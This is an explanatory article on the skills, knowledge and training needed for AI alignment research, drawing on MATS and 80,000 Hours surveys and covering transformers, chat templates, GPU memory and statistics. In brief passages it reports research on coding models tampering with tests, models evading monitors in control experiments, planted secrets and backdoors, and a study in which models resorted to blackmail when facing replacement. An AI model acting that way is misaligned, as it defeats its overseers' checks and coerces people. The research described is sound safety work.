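# Skills and knowledge needed for AI alignment research

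## What alignment researchers do and how their skills have been studied

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It deals mostly with large neural networks, especially the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Engineers train these models instead of programming their behaviour line by line. They choose a training signal, such as how well the model predicts the next word of a text or how highly people rate its answers, and a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to improve that signal. Because the signal only approximates what the engineers want, a model can improve on it without doing what they intended. For example, if a coding model receives a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests, training may favour better programs,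 but it may also favour tampering with the tests.

Detection is a separate problem because good behaviour in tests is only partial evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Testers cannot anticipate every situation, and a model may respond differently to an input that looks like a test. Much of the work is therefore finding out what a trained model would do, whether or not anyone then changes it.

"AI safety" is a broader term than "alignment" and also covers work against the misuse of AI and work on laws, standards and company rules. Most of the literature on skills uses the broader term, but definitions of it vary. A main source of data is MATS, a fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley and London that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a report on hiring for MATS, uses "AI safety" to mean only technical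 work on present and future AI, excluding governance, policy and ethics. For autumn 2026, MATS invited applications in seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. An employer who used the term "AI safety talent" in 2026 could therefore have meant security engineers or founders of new institutes as well as alignment researchers.

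### Research areas

Interpretability researchers study what a trained network computes internally. They record the numbers that pass through the network as it processes chosen inputs, guess what some of them represent, and alter them to see whether the output changes as predicted. Other researchers build evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. They write tasks, run models on them, and read the transcripts to check that the scores reflect what the test is meant to measure. Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. Control researchers look for safeguards that hold even if a system works against its operators. In a typical control project, they build a monitor, have a model try to get harmful work past it, and count how often the model succeeds. Theorists work with definitions and proofs. They state an assumption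 about how a system learns or chooses, derive what follows, and look for counterexamples.

Governance belongs to the wider field, but it depends on technical results, and some organizations recruit for both governance and technical work. MATS interviewed employers in late 2025 and found that governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts through meetings, memos, briefs and reports. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) lists a wide range of governance work: legal research, policy-relevant technical research, advocacy and lobbying, compliance work and writing internal rules at AI companies, and supporting cooperation between interested parties.

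A single technical project can draw on most of the skills that the field asks for. Suppose a team wants to know whether auditors could catch a model that hides information from its users. The team has to argue that the case matters, which takes a threat model, a specific step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. It also has to produce a model that hides something, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Auditors who do not know the secret then try various methods of extracting it. The team also needs a model with no secret for comparison, to check whether a method reports secrets that aren't there. Running the experiment takes working code and a lot of computing power. Interpreting the results takes some statistics, because a few successes may be luck, and the write-up has to let outsiders judge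 whether the planted secret resembles anything a real system would conceal. Choosing this experiment over others the team could have run takes research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth doing.

### Skill, knowledge and credentials

Lists of requirements for alignment research often fail to distinguish between skills, knowledge and credentials. A skill is something a person can do, knowledge is something a person knows, and a credential, such as a degree, publication or reference, is evidence of either that a stranger can use. For example, a physicist may know how to multiply two matrices, the basic operation of a neural network, but be unable to find the one faulty multiplication that ruins a training run without producing an error message. Her doctorate is strong evidence of her knowledge but weak evidence that she can debug.

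Published papers are harder to classify because they are both credentials and samples of a researcher's work. When a paper has several authors, though, an outsider can seldom tell who had the idea and who wrote the code.

MATS's evaluation form separates skill from knowledge. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and "mission alignment", which roughly means commitment to the programme's purpose. Level of education is not one of these scores, but *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* includes it in the application data it uses to try to predict them. Some jobs do have formal requirements, however. Żurek points out that certain government posts may require a law or policy degree, citizenship or a security clearance, regardless of the applicant's ability.

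### The sources on skills

Much of what is publicly known about who can do this work and what employers want comes from three collections of employers' opinions and one statistical analysis of applicants to MATS.

The earliest collection dates from the winter and spring of 2024, when yams (a pseudonym) and colleagues held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, heads of organizations, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. They began with a claim they had often heard, that the field's main shortage was of research leaders, and they also wanted to keep MATS's training in line with what employers needed. The interviewees spoke anonymously, and the team merged their views into what they call a "collective, distilled consensus". The report distinguishes between types of organization, such as large AI companies and groups of fewer than ten staff, but does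 not show how many interviewees held a given view or how strongly the rest disagreed. It leaves out governance organizations because the team judged its data on them too thin. The report also introduced MATS's labels Iterator, for people who run experiments within an existing agenda, Connector, for people who create new agendas, and Amplifier, for people who make others more productive.

In a comment under the forum copy of *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, the lead author asked readers to treat its priorities as advice for some months rather than as permanent advice.

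MATS studied the subject again in the fourth quarter of 2025 through 23 interviews. John Teichman conducted and analysed them all and wrote the report. The interviewees were mostly team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose these organisations based on its own understanding of the field. It describes the result as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and warns that its observations on governance are based on fewer interviews than those on technical work.

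Neither report lists its interviewees, so differences between the two rounds may reflect changes in the field or just a different set of people. Reading them as a trend is still partly fair, since MATS presented the later report as an update. Nobody has properly checked the forecasts. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not expressly assessed this and that the archetypes still seemed "pretty solid". MATS also trains researchers for many of the employers it interviews, which gives it unusual access and perhaps a tendency to interpret the field's needs as needs for fellowships.

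The third collection comes from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that runs a job board. For its *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 people who run organizations that, in the survey's terms, work on making advanced AI go well. They asked what sort of people these leaders expected to hire in the coming years, how a newcomer could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. The sample is senior and covers policy as well as research, which is useful where the MATS interviews are weakest. However, the published account is a short newsletter for job hunters, with no response rate, questionnaire or tables. It lists training programmes in order of mention without stating how often each was mentioned, and readers cannot tell how many respondents support a given claim.

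Job advertisements also show what employers want. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* uses postings from the 80,000 Hours job board, so it doesn't rely on the memories of a few dozen leaders. However, advertisements list what employers hope for, which may differ from what the people they hire have.

The fourth source, MATS (2026), is a set of working pages generated on 10 May 2026. It contains 31 analyses of how the fellowship selects people, with data from cohorts 6 to 10. Cohort 10, for summer 2026, had 2,203 unique applicants and was the first cohort for which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Previously, each "stream" (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) judged its own applicants. For cohort 10, a language model screened the first round of applications, then graded the remaining applicants' materials against written criteria. The streams ranked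 the roughly 600 people who advanced, and MATS made about 120 offers.

Mentor ratings exist only for earlier cohorts, because cohort 10 had not yet done any research when the pages appeared. They cover 95 fellows in cohort 6, 76 in cohort 7, 106 in cohort 8 and 93 in cohort 9. Each form has four scores, but according to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in each cohort. A mentor who thinks well of a fellow's research therefore tends to rate the fellow's knowledge and commitment highly too, which makes the "AI safety knowledge" rating a poor measure of knowledge in particular.

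These pages need more caution than the interviews because they are unsigned and show signs of having been written by an AI assistant. The notes on method refer to "project memory" and to a file named CLAUDE.md, in which users of Anthropic's coding assistant leave it instructions. The pages also contain inconsistencies. The overview gives a maximum for how much of the variation in mentor ratings application data can explain, but lists a cohort that exceeds it. The C2 page reports 57 fellows in cohort 7 and 67 in cohort 8, while MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports 37 and 58 for the same analysis. The pages also describe cohort 10 as having just started in May, although MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement gives its dates as June through August.

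However, the announcement gives the same numbers of fellows (120) and mentors (100), and the working pages list several of their faults, including a bug that swapped two parts of the application form. MATS's programme pages describe the selection stages but do not include the statistics, so these cannot be checked against an official version. It is safest to use the analysis for patterns that recur in several cohorts and to give little weight to any single figure.

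### Correlation and AUC

The analysis uses two statistics. One is the correlation, a number from −1 to +1 that shows how closely two measures go together across a group of people. At +1, people who score higher on one measure always score higher on the other, at −1 they always score lower on the other, and near 0 one score helps little in guessing the other.

AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1.0 means the measure ranks every success above every failure.

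For cohort 10, success mostly means that at least one stream ranked the applicant, which is a decision made during selection. A test score could match these decisions well without predicting anything about the research that followed. Predictive validity, or how well a selection measure forecasts later performance, has to be judged from the mentor ratings, and even these are one person's judgement of a few weeks' work.

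Selection distorts both statistics. In cohort 10, a composite score combining research skills, technical execution and soft skills largely decided which applicants the streams saw. The score will look accurate across the whole pool because the applicants it screened out had almost no chance of being ranked. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* therefore gives a separate AUC for applicants who passed the screen and treats it as the fairer test.

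The mentor ratings have the opposite distortion, because mentors rate only those who got in. A comment from MATS's side in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* puts acceptance in summer 2025 at 4.3% of first-stage applicants. Fellows therefore resemble one another in whatever MATS selected for, and a test that is quite useful for turning away the weakest applicants may show almost no correlation with performance among them. The analyses that try to forecast ratings are also small, with between 55 and 67 fellows per cohort. With 60 people, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.25 about one time in twenty. The pages make no overall correction for the number of comparisons, and rely instead on whether a result repeats from cohort to cohort.

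None of this data can show what the training itself adds. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. MATS looks for applicants who are already close to qualified (yams et al., 2024), so alumni who do well afterwards might have done so without the fellowship. Thomas-Walters proposes following up applicants who narrowly missed a place, whose scores and contact details the programmes already hold.

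## Deep learning knowledge and engineering

Most alignment research is experimental, and most of its experiments use language models. For example, a team that plants a secret in a model and asks auditors to find it has to know how the model turns text into numbers, how each stage of training changed it, how it produces an answer, and how to run all of this on rented hardware. Mistakes in these areas usually produce a plausible number rather than stopping the program, so researchers need much of this knowledge to notice when a result is wrong.

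### Tokens and the transformer

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or a word with the space before it, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of, say, 4,096 numbers learned in training.

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions in the text. From the list at each position, attention computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the key at each position up to that point, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's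 length, and the softmax function converts them into weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. A feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. Both steps add their output to the list they started from, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

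Multiple-choice evaluations often give wrong scores because of how text is split into tokens. A common method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answers "A", "B", "C" and "D". But "A" and "A" with a space before it are different vocabulary entries, and if the script looks up one while the model puts its probability on the other, the score ends up near chance. The researcher may then report that a model lacks a dangerous ability that it has. The difference is easy to overlook. LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates*, part of the documentation for a common testing tool, explains that switching on chat formatting also removes the space the tool otherwise puts before the answer. Tokenization causes errors in interpretability research too, such as when a person's name takes up three tokens and researchers record the activations at the first, before the model has processed the rest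 of the name.

### The training sequence

Engineers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues a document but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The scorer may be an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or a second model trained on people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

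Someone who ignores a chat model's training history will choose the wrong comparison. If a team fine-tunes a model to keep a secret and compares it with the original, an auditing method that merely detects fine-tuning will seem to detect secrets. The comparison model needs the same amount of fine-tuning, on harmless data.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more willing to produce harmful text. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether the content of the data or the fine-tuning process itself causes this. It compared models fine-tuned on benign questions with human-written answers to models fine-tuned on the same questions with their own answers. The models trained on their own answers had much lower harmfulness scores, which suggests that new content causes most of the loss of safety, although even self-generated answers eventually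 lowered safety slightly.

Knowing the sequence also helps a researcher decide which method to try first. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, by Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez, recommends starting with 10 to 100 messages in a chat window, then adding worked examples to the prompt. The next step is to generate several answers and keep the best according to a scorer ("best-of-N"), followed by supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning only as a last resort. Best-of-N needs no training, and it shows what highly rated answers look like. If a reward for passing tests favours programs that tamper with the tests, those programs will probably appear among the top samples. A researcher who goes straight to reinforcement learning may see only a rising reward curve and mistake it for success.

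### Sampling and chat templates

A program writes an answer by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before applying softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model's answer to a harmful request depends on one token, with a 90% chance of refusing and a 10% chance of complying at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the chance of complying falls to about 1.2%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so the model always refuses.

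A researcher who estimates the rate of a rare behaviour at temperature 0 can record a rate of zero for a behaviour that users will see every day. In the fine-tuning experiments, a higher temperature always gave a higher average harmfulness score for the Llama-based models. Temperature 0 does suit other purposes. *CharBench* (2025), a test of how well models handle individual characters, used it to make answers repeatable.

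For chat models, a conversation also has to become a single sequence of tokens. A chat template does this by inserting markers that show where each speaker's turn starts and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model that use different markers. Using the wrong markers drastically reduces performance. Performance also suffers when a tokenizer adds a start-of-text marker that the template has already supplied. If the prompt lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

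A slightly wrong template is harder to notice than these obvious failures, because it may lower a score by only a few points and make the model look weaker. Templates can also differ unexpectedly. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) studied one model family in four sizes and found that the two larger sizes used a template that adds an empty reasoning section to the prompt, while the smaller sizes did not. The researchers used each model's own template and checked every prompt by converting it to tokens and back.

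Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a chat template may delete some of those steps from the model's later inputs. The template of the open model Qwen-3 keeps the reasoning from the current task but removes earlier reasoning, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains. A researcher studying whether a model follows a hidden plan across a long conversation could wrongly conclude that it has none, when the template had deleted the plan from the model's input.

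Templates also affect safety results through training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" models to imitate larger "teachers" on harmless instructions, either with chat markers or in plain text. They then tested every student with chat markers. The Gemma student complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before this training, 19.2% after training in plain text and 51.4% after training with chat markers. The Gemma student trained with chat markers also gave better ordinary answers than the one trained in plain text.

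Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss of safety mainly to the student's template. Their figures support this only loosely, because the Gemma student's compliance stayed below 20% when only the student or only the teacher used chat markers, and jumped only when both did. Earlier work on Llama 2 also found that the match between training and test formats matters. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), models lost safety when training and testing used the same template, and often kept more of it when the researchers left a safety instruction out of training and added it at test time.

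No single prompt format is right for every experiment. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions each and left out the chat template because it lowered accuracy on all six. That is defensible in a test of ability, which aims to find the best a model can do, but a safety test without the template would measure a condition that ordinary users never encounter. Where the choice is unclear, a researcher can report results with and without the template, as *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) does for its 30 models.

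### PyTorch and model APIs

Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, mostly use PyTorch, a Python library for building and training neural networks. PyTorch stores numbers in tables called tensors, and many of the worst errors involve the tensors' shapes. For example, a researcher might train a simple classifier on a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. The predictions come as a column of 1,000 numbers and the labels as a flat list of 1,000. If the researcher subtracts one from the other, PyTorch gives no error message and returns a table of a million differences instead of 1,000. Training on the squared differences then teaches the classifier to predict the average label for every statement, and the researcher may conclude that the model contains no information about truth.

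Comparing the starting loss with a value worked out in advance catches some bugs of this kind. The loss of a language model is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. Before training, a model has no reason to prefer any token. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token should have a probability of about 1/128,000, which gives a starting loss of

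−ln(1/128,000) = ln(128,000) ≈ 11.8.

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher known for his teaching on neural networks, recommends this check at the start of any training run, and the blog post *Bias initialization* (2023) applies it to a classifier. A starting loss of 30 suggests the output layer's initial scores are too large, which makes the model confidently wrong. A value near 17 probably means the code uses logarithms to base 2. A value well below 11.8 suggests that the weights are not random, or that the average includes padding positions, which have a loss of zero. If the loss starts correctly but soon falls almost to zero, the model may have access to the token it is supposed to predict.

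The figure applies only to training from scratch. A pre-trained model should start fine-tuning with a much lower loss, so a starting loss near 11.8 suggests that its weights didn't load. By the same reasoning, Perez says that for a task with two equally common answers, the loss on new examples should end up below ln 2, about 0.69. He also advises checking accuracy, since the loss on new examples can get worse while accuracy improves.

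Other projects query the model through an API, which lets a program send prompts to a company's servers and receive the answers. The code is simpler, but a study may need tens of thousands of calls, and some will fail. *James' API LLM evaluations workflow library* consists largely of a single file that handles caching (storing answers to avoid paying for them twice), retries, parallel calls and token probabilities.

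Each of these conveniences can distort results. If a cache cannot distinguish repeated requests, a researcher who asks for 100 samples for one prompt gets the same answer 100 times, and a behaviour that occurs half the time appears to occur always or never. If the provider's safety filter blocks the most harmful requests and the script drops failed calls, the refusal rate omits the cases that matter most.

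### Reading activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. To read them in PyTorch, a researcher attaches a small function called a hook to a layer. The hook copies the residual stream as the model runs and can also change the numbers before the next layer receives them.

One common use of activations is the linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers have trained probes to detect deceptive answers. A researcher who doesn't understand layers and positions might probe a layer too early to contain the relevant information and get a false negative. High accuracy for the wrong reason is more dangerous. If all the deceptive examples in the training data are longer than the honest ones, the probe can learn to detect length instead of deception, score 95%, and then fail on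 new conversations.

Another use is steering. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggests an exercise with 32 happy and 32 sad prompts. The learner averages the activations for each group, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the residual stream while the model writes. A second model then rates whether the answers have become happier. Adding too little changes nothing, and adding too much produces nonsense that the second model may still score. The learner therefore needs to read the outputs as well as the ratings, and to compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same size.

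### Running many jobs at once

Speed is very important in this work. Perez lists rough criteria for people who collaborate with him on experiments outside interpretability, and gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, including 45 percentage points for speed of implementation. He advises keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours so that they can run overnight, and cutting large test sets to 1,000 examples, or 300 at the least. This is one researcher's standard, and he presents it as a target that took him years to meet.

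Parallel jobs also make results more reliable. A researcher who trains only one model per condition cannot know whether a difference comes from the condition or from ordinary variation between runs. The fine-tuning study reported the range of harmfulness across five similarly fine-tuned models, and the Llama 2 study repeated its fine-tuning with three random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices.

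How many jobs can run depends mainly on the memory of the graphics processing units (GPUs). Full training needs much more of it than running a finished model. For each weight, training also stores a gradient, which shows how a change in that weight would affect the loss, and Adam, the usual method for updating weights, stores two running averages of past gradients. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes and a 32-bit number takes 4. For a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), this gives:

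| What the GPU stores | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model: 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB |
| Training: 32-bit weights | 4 | 32 GB |
| Training: gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Training: Adam's two averages | 8 | 64 GB |
| Training: total | 16 | 128 GB |

The activations that the GPU holds during training take memory beyond the 128 GB. Engineers often save memory by using 16-bit numbers for part of the work, and plain gradient descent without Adam would need only 64 GB in this example. Running a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits, which is consistent with the hardware in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, which used two 80 GB GPUs for each of its 70-billion-parameter models and a single GPU for the others.

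Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way around the cost of training. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 parameters. A rank-16 LoRA adapter consists of a matrix B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and a matrix A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model uses W + BA, usually with a scaling factor on the second term. The adapter has

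2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters,

which is 0.8% of the original. If adapters added the same share across the whole 8-billion-parameter model, then the adapters with their gradients and Adam averages would take about 1 GB at 32 bits, next to 16 GB of frozen weights. Budathoki and colleagues trained their students with rank-8 adapters on four GPUs of a type sold for gaming.

In exchange for this saving, BA can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions. An auditing method that works on a LoRA model may be detecting this narrow change and could fail on a model whose developers trained all the weights. A simpler mistake is forgetting to load the adapter at test time, so that the researcher tests the original model and wrongly reports that fine-tuning had no effect.

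Shortening inputs to make a job fit in memory can do more harm than running out of memory, which usually just stops the job with a clear message. For example, if a monitor trains on transcripts missing their last third, and the sabotage usually happens at the end, it will learn from examples that look harmless but are labeled "sabotage".

### What current courses teach

The best-documented course in these skills is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London with its material free online. Applicants must code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. According to ARENA's call for applicants, the October 2026 course begins with an optional week on PyTorch, backpropagation (the method for computing gradients) and optimization. Participants then build and train a transformer, study reinforcement learning, RLHF and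 LoRA, and build evaluations and agents. They finish with a week-long project, usually replicating a paper.

ARENA surveyed the 26 participants of its previous course, in May and June 2026, at the start and end. Participants rated their own skills out of 10 and estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone:

| Week | Self-rating before | Self-rating after | Estimated weeks alone |
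|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The figures are untested self-assessments from people who liked the course (8.8 out of 10 on average), so they are better for comparing topics than for measuring skill. Reinforcement learning appears hardest to learn alone and evaluations easiest, although participants also found the evaluation exercises less polished than the others.

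ARENA's material covers much of what experiments require, but with a different emphasis. The interpretability chapter has 12 sets of exercises, while reinforcement learning and evaluations have five each, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026). One participant asked whether interpretability still deserved so much weight given what industry now wants. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including baselines and statistical significance. The most frequent requests were for new material on working with coding agents, red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and scalable oversight, and for more on AI control. The published topic lists have no separate entry for chat templates, GPU memory or training across several GPUs. A commenter on Nanda's guide argued that industry employers particularly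 value experience of fine-tuning on several GPUs.

ARENA has kept up with the research in other respects. In *New ARENA material*, its founder Callum McDougall announced exercises in early 2026 on probes for deception, automated agents that question other models, and emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. In one exercise, the learner works out why a steering experiment failed. This is closer to daily research than solving a problem with a known method, because most of the failures described above first appear as unexplained results.

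Other courses cover similar subjects with less programming. A 2026 University of Chicago course has eight lectures on interpretability, five on alignment and the rest on agents. The eight-week reading group in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) leaves neural networks and transformers to self-study and sets no work outside its meetings. Participants can learn what RLHF is, but not how to recognise a faulty training run. TARA, a programme in the Asia-Pacific region, instead teaches ARENA's exercises on Saturdays over 14 weeks so that people can attend while working.

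### How much depth API research needs

People disagree about whether researchers who work only through APIs need to understand a model's internals. Employers' requirements suggest that they can at least start without knowing much about them. In its 2026 advertisement for a four-month fellowship, Anthropic requires fluent Python but lists experience with deep learning frameworks only as something strong candidates may have. It also tells applicants that they need no previous machine learning experience. Many useful experiments study only a model's inputs and outputs. In one project, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies with access to email and sensitive information, and found that models from several developers resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

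However, these criteria do not fully establish that fellows can do the work without deep learning knowledge. Fellows work on open models as well as through APIs, and an employer who admits people without deep learning experience may expect them to gain it with a mentor's help.

Researchers need deep technical knowledge mainly to interpret results. Another group of fellows trained a student model on number sequences generated by a teacher model with a planted preference for owls. The student acquired the preference, but only if it shared the teacher's base model. Someone who knew nothing about attention could run this experiment, but they would be unlikely to think of varying the base model without knowing the sequence of training stages. API access also limits what a researcher can check. The CharBench team left out several leading commercial models because, without access to their tokenizers,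 it could not analyse how tokenization affected the models' answers.

The disagreement is partly about which knowledge counts as "internals". Tokens, sampling, templates and the stages of training affect every API result, and a researcher who does not understand them will misread some results. Writing attention from scratch or attaching hooks matters much less for this work. Nanda considers coding a simple transformer essential, but his advice is for interpretability, and he tells learners to spend at most a month on the basics before starting research. McDougall used to advise learners to do exercises such as writing the matrix multiplications in attention without AI help, but now generally recommends using AI to go faster and doing only some exercises in full.

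All of this is advice and hiring criteria, with no comparison of error rates between API researchers who know the internals and those who don't. API researchers can repeat a surprising result on an open model, where they can inspect the tokenizer, template and activations, but that takes PyTorch and GPU skills that API work doesn't otherwise require.

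## Mathematics for theory and for experiments

The experiments described so far need little mathematics beyond the first two years of a technical degree. Nearly all technical researchers use linear algebra, probability, basic statistics and calculus. Theorists also use more specialised fields, but each research programme uses only a few of them, so someone well prepared for one programme may know little of what another needs.

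### The shared subjects

Linear algebra is the study of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and matrices, which are tables of numbers that transform vectors. Attention, probes, steering and LoRA all consist of operations on vectors and matrices. Attention compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Dividing a dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers use the cosine to judge whether two directions inside a network, such as two probes, pick up the same thing.

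Probability matters most when the behaviour of interest is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and that one action in 10,000 is sabotage. In a million actions, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 acts of sabotage and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A researcher who describes the monitor only as "99% accurate" omits the figure people need to judge whether it is usable.

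Training relies on gradients, which are computed with calculus. Some researchers also use gradients to find which parts of an input matter to the output, and they need to know when this misleads them. If a classifier passes a score of 10 through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), the output is 0.99995 and the slope at that point is about 0.00005. A gradient method would rate the input as unimportant, even if removing it would lower the score to 0 and the output to 0.5.

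### Nearly perpendicular directions

Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its activations. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to represent far more features than that. It could do so if the directions only had to be nearly perpendicular.

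To see how many would fit, draw two directions at random in d dimensions. A standard tail bound limits the chance that their cosine is far from 0:

P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2).

With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the chance is below three in a billion. Now draw N directions. They form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is less than N²/2, so the expected number of pairs that break the limit is less than

(N²/2) × 2 exp(−dε²/2) = N² exp(−dε²/2).

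This is at most 1 as long as N ≤ exp(dε²/4) = exp(10.24) ≈ 28,000. If the average number of bad pairs is below 1, some draws must have none, so there is a set of about 28,000 directions all within 6 degrees of perpendicular to one another. With a tenth as many directions, a random draw would contain a bad pair with probability at most 1%. The number of such directions grows exponentially with d, so doubling the dimensions squares it, to about 780 million.

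Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. If a network reads a feature by taking the dot product with its direction, any other active feature of equal strength can add or subtract up to 0.1. For random directions, the typical error from k other active features is √k/64, which is about 0.16 with 100 active features and as large as the signal with 4,096. Features can therefore share dimensions only if few of them are active at once. Interpretability researchers call this sharing of dimensions superposition. It explains why labelling neurons one at a time often fails, since each neuron takes part in many unrelated features. The derivation shows only that there is room for superposition, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given network uses it.

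The same arithmetic helps with interpreting cosines. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six times the typical size for random directions, 1/64, though it would look negligible in three dimensions. But real activations tend to cluster along a few directions, so a fair comparison uses directions drawn from the model's own activations.

### Comparing two failure rates

Suppose a model gives 12 bad answers to 100 prompts before fine-tuning, and 20 bad answers to another 100 afterwards. The standard error of the difference, or how much it would typically vary by chance, is

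√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.0515.

Dividing the difference of 0.08 by this gives z ≈ 1.55. If fine-tuning had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model got worse, but not evidence that it stayed the same. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

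An experiment needs about 330 prompts per condition to detect a true gap of this size 80% of the time, at the usual threshold of z = 1.96. With Perez's minimum of 300 test examples, it would detect the gap about 75% of the time.

The calculation also depends on how the team collected the answers. Suppose both versions answered the same 100 prompts, and the 20 that the fine-tuned model got wrong include all 12 that the original got wrong. The versions then differ on eight prompts, and the fine-tuned model did worse on all of them. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. The totals of 12 and 20 are the same as before, but the evidence is now strong. Conversely, treating ten answers to each of ten prompts as 100 independent results can overstate the evidence, because a single odd prompt could account for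 most of the bad answers.

### Fields used by theoretical programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds alignment research in areas that it orders from most theoretical to most empirical. According to Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, the five most theoretical are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory.

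Learning theory studies when a learner that does well on its examples will also do well on new ones. AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that infinitely many functions fit the same training data but disagree elsewhere, so a model can pass training and still act unsafely in a new setting. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, have applied learning theory to backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a particular trigger input. They proved that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, there is also an efficient way to detect triggers in that class. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists 15 projects, including Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Researchers in this area often prove regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than the best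 available policy. AISI warns that an average-case bound still allows single errors, which is a serious gap if one error could be catastrophic.

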